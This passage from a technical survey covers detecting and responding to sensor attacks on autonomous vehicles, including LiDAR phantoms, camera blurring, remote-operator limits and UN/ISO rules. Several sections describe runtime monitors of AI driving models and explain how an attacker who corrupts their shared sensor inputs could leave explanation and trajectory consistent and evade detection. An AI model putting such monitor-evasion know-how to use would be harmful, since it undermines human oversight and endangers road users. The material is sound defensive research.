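- The curvature cue rises when the car turns more or less sharply than planned, which may mean that someone has interfered with the steering commands.
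- The time-to-collision cue rises as the car gets closer in time to the nearest threat on its path.
- The observation cue rises when the LiDAR readings look unlike those from normal driving.

The score is

*IRS* = 1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃)

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the three cues in the order above. RAIL intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3. Suppose a phantom makes the observation cue 0.9 and the time-to-collision cue 0.5, while the steering is normal. The score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.73, or about 0.42, so RAIL intervenes. With these weights, the observation cue cannot exceed the threshold alone, even at its maximum of 1. The score measures danger in general and is not the probability of an attack, because an ordinary near miss also raises it.

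RAIL then chooses a "shield", such as a speed cap, a bias towards braking or a limit on steering, and mixes its action with the normal one:

*u* = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αã*

Here *a* is the driving software's normal action, *ã* is the shield's action and *α* is the shield's share of control, which grows with risk. Suppose the normal action is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the shield's action is to brake at 3. If *α* is 0.25, the car holds its speed. If *α* rises to 0.75, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

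A person can override the car at any time, and RAIL learns from these overrides. A shield gets credit if nobody takes over within a set period, minus a penalty for how far it changed the normal action. Without the penalty, RAIL used its shields too much, and in a test on the MetaDrive driving simulator, the average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the share of successful trips fell from 85% to 74%.

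The researchers also simulated two attacks, each in five-second bursts every 30 seconds. One added false steering or acceleration commands, as an intruder on the vehicle's internal network might. The other overwrote LiDAR readings to create a phantom object 4 metres ahead. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, the earlier human-supervised method that completed the most trips.

| Attack and method | Trips completed safely | Attacked runs with a human takeover | Attacked runs ending in a collision or off the road |
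|---|---|---|---|
| False commands, HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False commands, RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| LiDAR phantom, HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| LiDAR phantom, RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

RAIL reduced failures and takeovers under both attacks, but it increased completed trips only slightly. The figures need some caution because a safe trip is one without a collision or a departure from the road, so 62% and 65% cannot both describe the same set of HAIM runs. The paper also gives no false positive rate for the interventions, and the simulated cars drove at city speeds.

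### Guardauto's cooperating protectors

RAIL and REACT each make their decision in one place. *Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each module of Autoware its own protector, which looks for unusual memory use, unknown programs and abnormal requests to the operating system. The protector can restart the module or replace it with a backup.

One faulty module can make later modules behave abnormally too, and restarting all of them would interrupt more of the driving software than necessary. The protectors therefore cooperate to find the source. If sensor fusion fails and object tracking then misbehaves, the process is as follows:

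1. The tracking protector asks the protectors of the modules that supply its data whether they have also detected a failure.
2. The fusion protector reports one, so the tracking protector waits.
3. The fusion protector finds no failure in the modules that supply fusion, so it repairs its own module and reports that the failure is over.
4. The tracking protector checks again and repairs tracking only if the problem remains.

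Cheng and colleagues simulated five combinations of failures, and the protectors identified the source every time. The team assumed that switching to an already running backup took 0.65 seconds. Full recovery then took about 1.5 seconds when only fusion had failed and 2.7 seconds when four modules had. In a test where the backup was not yet running, the replacement alone took an average of 4.6 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second would travel about 139 metres in that time, which equals the full stopping distance in the earlier motorway example.

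Guardauto excludes physical attacks on sensors. Restarting the LiDAR software would not help while an attacker was still shining a laser at the sensor, and later modules might wait indefinitely for the LiDAR to recover. But the exchange between protectors could still be useful, because if a perception defence had already reported the LiDAR as suspect, the car could attribute strange results from fusion and tracking to the same attack.

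The three systems therefore provide very different amounts of evidence about perception attacks:

| System | What the researchers tested | Perception attack in the test |
|---|---|---|
| REACT | Choice of response to a camera attack and an entertainment-system intrusion | Only as a written description |
| RAIL | Driving with false control commands and with a LiDAR phantom | Yes, in simulation |
| Guardauto | Recovery from a memory attack, a software crash and simulated module failures | No |

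### Handing over to a driver

A driver who is watching the road can check an alert without relying on the car's sensors, but one who has looked away needs time first.

In the Tempe crash, the operator took the steering wheel about one second after looking up. Watching the road was her job, so a level 3 driver who is allowed to read would probably need longer. In the earlier example of a possible vehicle 50 metres ahead, there are only 0.8 seconds to decide, so the car has to respond by itself first. The driver can help only if that response leaves enough time.

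One crash is weak evidence for a general takeover time. The paper on RAIL's experiment reports how often people took over but not how long they needed, and it leaves a fuller study of their workload to future work.

A driver can't act on a warning that reads "Sensor inconsistency", but "Car ahead may not be real, check the road" directs their attention to the right place. The software can produce the second message only if the alert identifies the suspect object and the kind of error.

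False alarms would probably make even a clear warning less effective. With five false alerts an hour and one real attack in 100,000 hours, a driver who always ignored the warning would almost always be right. Each unnecessary warning interrupts the driver and makes the next one less credible, so designers can set a higher threshold for warning the driver than for slowing the vehicle slightly.

### Asking a remote operator

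In a car without a driver, the nearest substitute is an agent in an operations centre. At the robotaxi company Waymo, these agents respond to queries from the car but do not drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

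The person's thinking time adds much more delay. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds" and said such requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits and can reject the advice.

A car may still accept bad advice from a remote agent. The NTSB describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. All seven declined to disclose how often their cars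 receive remote help.

During a sensor attack, a remote operator may have no better information than the car, because the operator sees the road through the car's sensors. How much this matters depends on the attack:

- If an attacker adds a phantom to the LiDAR data, the camera video still shows an empty road, so the operator can probably recognise the phantom.
- If a screen on a truck makes the software classify the truck as a person, the operator can see the truck and the screen.
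- If a laser blinds the camera, the operator loses the same view as the car.
- If false satellite signals shift the car's position, a map on the operator's display may show the car in the wrong lane.

The car should tell the operator which sensor is suspect and show data from the others. Asking the operator "Is there a vehicle ahead?" is of little use if the only picture comes from the sensor under attack.

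Remote help is more useful once the car has stopped. If a Waymo car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to move a short distance at 2 mph. According to the company's letter, nobody had used the tool outside training. The agent would first need to know that the path to the shoulder was clear, which again depends on sensors that the attacker has not affected.

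### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The incident showed what can happen when many automated vehicles send requests for help at the same time, although it was not an attack.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. The outage also caused a surge of requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

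During San Francisco's December power outage, just over 800 Waymo robotaxis entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times, according to Waymo figures reported by The Voice of San Francisco, so some cars stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

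Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution when one car meets a dark signal, but it fails when the same event affects hundreds of cars, because a company that staffs for ordinary days has too few agents. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others. An agent who handles each car separately may not realise that one has to move before another can.

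Security alerts could overload remote staff even without an unusual event. If 3,000 cars each raised five false alerts an hour and an agent needed 30 seconds for each, the alerts alone would occupy 125 agents, more than the 70 Waymo has on duty. An attacker could also create a surge by disturbing sensors on a busy road. A car that asks for help therefore needs a time limit and a safe action to take if nobody answers. Waiting at a junction is a poor choice if hundreds of other cars are also waiting at junctions.

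Waymo's main technical remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. Flooding has since caused another problem that affected many cars at once. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November 2026 after robotaxis stopped on flooded streets.

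A fleet operator could share attack information in the same way. If several cars reported LiDAR interference at one junction, warning the next car could raise *p* for an alert there to about one in six, as in the earlier base-rate example. With the costs assumed above, that car should give its LiDAR less weight but not stop, and it would not need to ask anyone first.

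## Alerts in driving systems built on a single learned model

A warning to give the LiDAR less weight is useful only if the driving software lets engineers change that weight. In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. If the network combines camera and LiDAR data, it does so within its layers, where engineers cannot easily tell which values represent which sensor.

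Most of the responses described so far depend on the system being modular. LD3 changes the weights in a Kalman filter, PhySense corrects a label in a list of objects, and Autoware's graph disables a driving mode when a module that mode depends on fails. An end-to-end network may have no object list to correct, no fusion weights to change and no separate planner to receive the alert. Some end-to-end networks also produce an object list, but correcting it may not change the trajectory if the network calculates the trajectory from its internal values.

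### Four places to connect an alert

Engineers can still connect an alert to the driving system before, inside or after the network, or connect it to separate software. The table shows how each option might work when a perception defence reports that the camera data may be false.

| Connection point | Possible response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Remove or repair the camera images | The network may drive badly with missing or repaired images |
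| Network | Supply the alert as an extra input | The network has to learn how to drive when it receives one |
| Output | Cap the speed, or check the trajectory more strictly | A check needs reliable information about the surroundings |
| Separate fallback | Discard the trajectory and let other software drive | The fallback needs sensors that the attack has not affected |

Filtering the input leaves the network unchanged, so it is probably the easiest option to add. If an attack lasts for a frame or two, the software can repeat the last clean image. In a longer attack, that image soon becomes misleading because the car keeps moving.

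Conditioning the network on the alert takes more work. Developers would need training examples that pair alerts with cautious driving, and examples of false alerts so that the car does not stop for every alert. Even then, the network might not react, because no fixed rule would require it to.

### Camera attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser

*AD²* measures how camera attacks affect two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The researchers ran both on one 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They simulated three attacks by altering the camera images and left the other sensors alone:

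- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- SNAL makes small changes to the pixels that cause object detectors to report objects that are not there.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips to the picture.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

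| Frames blurred by Poltergeist | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With every camera frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Its intact LiDAR data did not protect it, because the network had not learned to rely on them when the camera failed.

Interfuser has a safety controller that applies fixed constraints to the network's output, and the researchers credit this controller for the smaller losses. But the controller gets its information about nearby objects from the same network. With every frame blurred, Interfuser completed only 9% of the route.

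The other two attacks had less consistent effects. Severe ESIA interference on every frame stopped Transfuser almost at the start, but the same interference on every fourth frame did not lower its score. Interfuser scored higher in several attacked runs than in the normal run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The results appear to come from one run per setting, so small differences mean little.

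### The AD² detector

The detector uses images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. One part of its network compares the three views, and another compares the two moments. The detector outputs either "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks.

The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test example correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation graphics card, so detection would add almost no delay.

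The perfect score covers only attacks that the detector was trained on, from attackers who did not know about it. A method that looked for unusual images without learning the attacks could partly separate the blurred images from clean ones, but could not separate the other two kinds at all. The test produced no false alerts, but it included only 1,780 clean examples. By the same statistical rule as before, that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 0.17% per check, or about 120 false alerts an hour at 20 checks a second.

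The alert did not change the driving in any of these experiments, because the researchers ran the detector on recorded images and measured the driving scores in runs without it. They did not test how much of the lost driving score a safe halt or a backup controller would recover. The alert identifies the kind of attack, which could help engineers choose between skipping a frame and stopping the car. It gives one label for all three cameras, so it does not show whether any of them is still usable.

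### HUDSON

A driving system that uses a language model can receive information about an attack as text. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, present HUDSON, in which a language model both looks for signs of an attack and chooses the car's next action:

1. Added code reads the tracked objects, the car's own position and speed, and the lane layout from modular driving software.
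2. HUDSON records these in a fixed format that separates the context, such as the type of road and the weather, from the events in each frame.
3. A template turns the record into English. Fixed instructions ask the model whether each object suits the location, whether its movement matches its speed, and whether it has suddenly changed or vanished.
4. If something does not fit, the model should predict the objects' movements from earlier frames and take this into account.
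5. The model picks one action from a list, such as slowing down or changing lane, and explains its choice.

In one example, a vehicle ahead slowed down and then disappeared from the detections. GPT-4 inferred that it was probably still there and chose to change lanes.

Song and colleagues tested HUDSON on 3,300 attack cases from CARLA. With GPT-4, it detected 2,748 of the attacks (83.27%) and chose a safe action in 2,850 cases (86.36%). HUDSON did not drive the car, so the 86.36% is a share of single decisions, not completed journeys.

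The paper's detection total matches its results for individual attacks, but its total for safe actions does not. The paper reports 880 safe actions in the 1,000 attacks on object tracking. The individual results imply about 775, assuming equal numbers of cases for each of the four attack goals, which is the split that reproduces the detection total. With 775, the overall share of safe actions would be about 83%.

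The results vary widely between attacks:

| Attack | Detected | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a vehicle, pedestrian or stop sign | 100% | 100% |
| Add a stop sign | 90% | 13% |
| Add a pedestrian | 72% | 77% |
| Shift a pedestrian into the car's path | 25% | 73% |
| Shift a vehicle out of the car's path | 48% | 45% |

GPT-4 usually detected that a false stop sign had appeared too suddenly, but it stopped anyway, which the test counts as a failure. With pedestrians, it often chose a safe action without detecting the attack. Detection and response are therefore separate skills, even when one model does both.

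Without the instructions, GPT-4 detected none of the attacks in a smaller test and chose a safe action in only 14.5% of 330 cases. Developers can therefore change how a language model responds to suspicious data through its instructions, without retraining it. The instructions caused few problems in 100 harmless scenes of seven frames each. GPT-4 wrongly called seven scenes inconsistent, five because the road was empty, and slowed down unnecessarily in ten.

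GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to reply, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 354 metres. The fastest of the three models tested took 2.39 seconds, during which the car travels 72 metres. Each case began with four clean frames, and GPT-4's success rate fell when it received fewer.

HUDSON is also not a true single-model system, because it needs the object list from modular software. Song and colleagues chose text input partly because a manipulated image could influence a model that processes camera images directly. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well such a model would recognise an attack on its own images.

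### Comparing the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory

A vision-language-action model processes camera images directly and produces both a written explanation and a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) proposes a runtime monitor that compares the two. If the explanation is "change lane to the left" but the trajectory turns into the kerb, the monitor raises an alert.

They tested the idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. They collected 150 explanations, with their trajectories, from simulations based on real drives. People then judged whether each explanation was true to the scene, safe and logical. Fifty failed, and 43 of those cited something the scene did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane.

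The researchers tested the monitor on the other 100 explanations. In 26 of these cases, the trajectory did not match the stated manoeuvre. The monitor uses another AI model, the judge, to score each match from 1 to 5, and raises an alert at 1 or 2. It worked best when the judge also received the trajectory's position relative to the lane. In one case, the stated manoeuvre was to move left around a bin. The car did move left within its lane, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading because the road curved right.

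| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alerts (of 74 matches) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, and only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, was almost fast enough to check each one. Jev's false positive rate was 30% per trajectory, so it could raise three false alerts a second. The researchers chose varied scenes, so the rate in ordinary traffic may differ.

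The alert threshold can be set to suit the response. If the monitor raises an alert only at a score of 1, 77% to 88% of its alerts are correct, but it catches at most 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues consider this setting suitable for a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. At a threshold of 4, the monitor catches at least 88% of mismatches, but fewer than half of its alerts are correct. They consider this setting good enough only for a minor step such as logging the plan for review. They tested the monitor on recorded plans, so none of its alerts affected the driving.

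### Why agreement does not show that the sensor data are true

The explanation and the trajectory come from the same model and the same sensor data. In symbols, the model calculates

(*c*, *τ*) = *f*(*o*, *ℓ*)

where *c* is the explanation, *τ* the trajectory, *o* the observations so far and *ℓ* the written instruction. The monitor compares *c* with *τ*. If an attacker changes *o*, both can be wrong in the same way.

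Even a perfect consistency monitor would miss an attack that leaves the model's explanation and trajectory in agreement. If an attacker hides a stationary vehicle from the camera, the model may produce an explanation that it is keeping its speed because the lane is clear, and a matching trajectory. The car then hits the vehicle. If the attacker adds a phantom vehicle instead, the explanation may be that the car is stopping for traffic ahead, and the car stops.

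Even without an attack, an unsafe plan can match its explanation. Yu and colleagues checked 100 trajectories, of which nine were unsafe, and two of those nine matched their explanations. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, five of the 15 unsafe trajectories matched theirs.

A mismatch is still a useful warning, since 27% of mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. An attack that disrupts the model's reasoning might cause a mismatch. But to test whether the lane is clear, the car has to compare the explanation with a source the attacker has not affected, such as radar. The written explanation could make this easier because it specifies which fact about the road to check.

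### Checking the trajectory and taking over

Another kind of monitor checks whether the trajectory is safe, without using the explanation. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that also takes control. It predicts the movements of the car and other road users over the next three seconds and looks for collisions. If enough recent checks find a danger, simpler software steers the car around the obstacle or slows it down. The network regains control only after a series of consecutive safe checks, so ARGUS, unlike most perception defences, has a rule for ending its response.

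In the CARLA simulator, adding ARGUS to three end-to-end systems raised the share of 220 routes that each completed without a violation from 14–17% to 33–40%. No system completed any of 20 longer routes, with or without ARGUS. Unlike the work on AD² and the Alpamayo monitor, these tests measured changes in driving, but they did not include sensor attacks.

ARGUS builds its map of the surroundings from the car's camera images, and its safety guarantee assumes accurate perception. If an attacker hides a vehicle from the cameras, both the network's plan and the monitor's predictions could omit it. When the researchers gave ARGUS the true positions from the simulator, the share of successful routes rose to 39–52%, so ordinary perception errors already reduce its benefit.

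Engineers could make an AD² alert another reason for ARGUS to take over. But the replacement software would still steer using the suspect images. A Simplex switch has the same problem when its trusted controller uses the same sensors. The alert would help more if the replacement software used LiDAR or radar instead.

### Safety layers in commercial systems

Companies that use large driving models have described independent safety layers, but in much less detail than the academic work. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that failures in a purely end-to-end system are hard to understand. Waymo's cars have a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, head of Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo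 says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's model keeps explicit objects and road features alongside its learned internal values, partly so that software can check its output while driving. This restores one of the connection points that a pure end-to-end network lacks. But the model also produces signals for validating the trajectory, and if the safety layer relies mainly on these, an attack on the sensors could mislead both the model and the safety layer. Neither post explains how independent the layer's view of the road is, or whether the layer receives security alerts.

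NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a separate classical one that serves as a fallback. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes this as redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA calls the classical perception and planning software safety-certified. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the end-to-end system, Alpamayo, drive when confidence is high and otherwise switches to the classical software.

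The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end systems. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone will not remove hallucinations, so the architecture has to be safe by design. That is a design goal but does not specify a separate safety layer.

In NVIDIA's arrangement, an alert could go to the evaluator, which already chooses between two complete driving systems. Confidence alone may not reveal an attack, since a convincing phantom could cause Alpamayo to produce a wrong output with high confidence. An alert would provide another trigger for switching to the classical software, provided that software can drive without the suspect sensor. The CLA offers level 2 assistance, so the driver is still supposed to be watching the road if the evaluator chooses wrongly.

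## What regulations and standards require

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cyber security, requires carmakers to detect attacks and keep data about them, but it doesn't require a car to change how it drives when it detects one. Newer rules on automated driving do require a safe fallback, though regulators wrote them mainly for faults and difficult driving conditions. A manufacturer that connects an alert to the brakes therefore does so largely by choice, and it then has to meet safety standards that hardly matter for a detector that only writes to a log.

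### Who has to respond under Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. An approval authority assesses the manufacturer's organisation, then each vehicle type. Several clauses of the consolidated text, in force since January 2025, concern detection and response.

| Clause | Duty | Does it require a response while driving? |
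|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1(d) | The authority checks documents for measures to "detect and respond to possible cyber security attacks" | No, it sets no place or deadline for the response |
| 7.2.2.2(g) | The manufacturer has processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks | No, staff outside the vehicle can do this |
| 7.2.2.3 | The manufacturer mitigates threats that need its response "within a reasonable timeframe" | No, a later software update could be enough |
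| 7.3.4 | The manufacturer protects the vehicle type against the risks it has identified | Only if no other measure is sufficient |
| 7.3.7 | The vehicle type has measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide forensic data | No, prevention need not change the driving |
| 7.4.1 | The manufacturer reports the results of its monitoring at least once a year | No |

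Clause 7.3.7 requires measures to "detect" and "prevent" attacks. A car can prevent some attacks by rejecting a forged message. Once a phantom vehicle is in the car's list of detected objects, prevention has failed, and the clause sets no requirement for what the car should do next.

An annex of threats and countermeasures comes closer to requiring the vehicle itself to act. The vehicle has to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives, including satellite positioning messages, and the manufacturer needs measures to detect and recover from denial-of-service attacks. A car could meet these requirements without changing how it drives. The annex also suggests that comparing data from different sources, as a consistency check does, could mitigate the manipulation of sensor data. This comparison is not required, and it appears alongside threats such as falsified mileage and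 speed records.

It is debatable whether the regulation covers every perception attack. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a misleading patch on the road doesn't touch any component. But its list of threats includes using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's reading, which resembles aiming a laser at a LiDAR. The countermeasure for that group of threats is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop the magnet or the laser.

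The best legal argument for an on-board response starts with the manufacturer's risk assessment. The manufacturer has to consider all relevant risks, including those missing from the list, and find another mitigation if the listed one is insufficient. If the assessment shows that an attack that hides a vehicle could lead to a collision within seconds, logging the attack is clearly not enough. The manufacturer could still choose a different remedy, such as more robust sensor fusion.

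The choice also affects what the authority tests. Clause 5.1.2 requires the authority to test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented, although it may test only a sample of them. The authority can test the braking if the manufacturer documents a braking response, but has no braking response to test if the manufacturer documents only a log.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

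On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, neither set covers driver assistance, so neither applies to a level 2 car.

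Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. This date replaces the estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which was about one month after the vote.

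The global technical regulation has no common start date for manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after the vote establishes the regulation, each country begins its own process to adopt some or all of it. Canada should update its standards "in the coming years", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States is also revising its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on topics including safety cases and remote assistance, but no separate chapter on cyber security.

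Both sets of rules leave much of the detail to the manufacturer. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Several of the resulting duties do not mention security alerts but could cover them.

The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft requires a safety case showing that the manufacturer has identified and mitigated hazards. Researchers have demonstrated LiDAR phantoms on a real vehicle, so a manufacturer would have difficulty defending a list of hazards that omits them.

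The draft global regulation states that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group. A car could break this rule by ignoring an alert and hitting a hidden vehicle, or by braking for a false alert and causing a rear-end collision. The Alliance objects that such an absolute rule makes no allowance for obscured sensors or stopping distances, and prefers a standard based on unreasonable risk.

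**Faults and fallback.** UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers normal, critical and failure situations. A British paper on GlobalAutoRegs gives five reasons for a mitigated risk condition, the new term for the end state of a fallback: collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the permitted operating conditions and failed handovers to a person. The list does not include attacks, but a manufacturer could treat a deceived LiDAR as a faulty one, or make trustworthy LiDAR data one of the operating conditions.

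The second option would affect how the car has to stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording that would require a vehicle that leaves its operating conditions to aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. An emergency stop in a live lane after every alert would be hard to reconcile with that aim. The draft global regulation requires the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. An alert from a damaged sensor after a crash would therefore not justify a pull-over like the one the Cruise car attempted.

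Vehicles have to store safety-relevant data. An amendment in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) specifies images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the recorded event. This may be too short to capture a gradual attack. The FusionRipper attack can take about ten seconds to build up a false position, so if the recorded event is a collision at the end, the images would miss the start of the attack. A perception defence's own log could fill this gap.

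Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), this requirement doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. Manufacturers might therefore not have to report a false alert that stops a car in a motorway lane under this requirement. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would widen a reporting category from compromised safety-relevant control units to any cyber security threat to such units. This would suit perception attacks better, because they can happen without compromising a control unit.

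On cyber security, the new framework stays in line with Regulations 155 and 156 (on software updates), according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products. This leaves alerts at the boundary between two sets of rules. Regulation 155 deals with attacks but not with how the car should drive afterwards. Regulation 185 covers driving and relies on other rules for much of its security. According to another British paper on GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 also contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them.

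### How the standards divide the work

The regulations set duties, and engineers mostly use ISO standards to meet them. Which standard applies depends largely on what causes the hazard. In each case in the table, a car brakes for a vehicle that isn't there.

| Standard | Subject | Possible cause of the braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A failing circuit in the LiDAR produces false points |
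| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault, and foreseeable misuse | A working LiDAR detects spray from a lorry as a solid object |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyber security throughout a vehicle's life | An attacker adds false points |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The detection network had too few examples of spray in its training data |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of a whole automated driving system | Any of these causes |

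ISO 21448 excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cyber security threats. ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps with both standards because a neural network can run on faulty hardware or perform poorly on hardware that works. ISO/TS 5083 combines the separate analyses for automation levels 3 and 4. An ISO draft has sections on applying the other standards, setting criteria for acceptable risk and defining safety requirements.

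A perception defence can fall under all five. If PercepGuard's software crashes, ISO 26262 applies. If PercepGuard flags a picture of a person on a bus, ISO 21448 covers the false alert, because there is no fault or attacker. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies because PercepGuard is a neural network. A security team that used only ISO/SAE 21434 could analyse every attack on the detector and still overlook ordinary false alerts, which are probably the most common way for the detector to cause harm.

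### When an alert can apply the brakes

Once a security alert can trigger braking, a security function affects a safety function, and ISO 26262 becomes relevant to the whole path from the detector to the brakes. When alerts are only logged, a false one wastes some storage and perhaps an analyst's time.

ISO 26262 gives hazards an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries (*S*, from 1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (*E*, from 1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (*C*, from 1 to 3). The standard's table of results is equivalent to adding the three ratings:

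*S* + *E* + *C* = 7 for ASIL A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D

A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM). Suppose an alert can trigger hard braking on a motorway. Illustrative ratings would be *S* = 3, because a fast rear-end collision can kill; *E* = 4, because other vehicles often follow closely; and *C* = 2, because most but not all drivers behind can react in time. The total is 9, which gives ASIL C. The sum excludes the probability of an attack because the rating concerns the harm from unnecessary braking, whatever its cause.

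Even a detector that never raises a false alert could use so much processing time that the planner on the same computer runs late. Engineers therefore have to separate the two programs or develop both to the level that the planner needs.

ISO 26262 uses a "fault-tolerant time interval", the time between a fault and the resulting hazard if nothing intervenes. The same idea works for attacks. In the earlier example with a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the car has about 0.8 seconds before it has to brake firmly. The delays in the motorway time budget add up to 0.9 seconds, which is slightly too long. Engineers need an upper limit on the total delay, since an average of 0.7 seconds would still allow some alerts to arrive late. The planner should also check that the detector is still sending messages.

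Alert messages need protection from attackers as well as from electrical noise. Safety engineers commonly add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, to reveal accidental changes. But an intruder on the vehicle's network can write a false alert and calculate the correct checksum for it. A message authentication code prevents this because only a sender with the secret key can calculate it, and a counter prevents the intruder from replaying an old alert. Regulation 155 requires the vehicle to verify messages from other vehicles, but measures to detect malicious internal messages only "should be considered".

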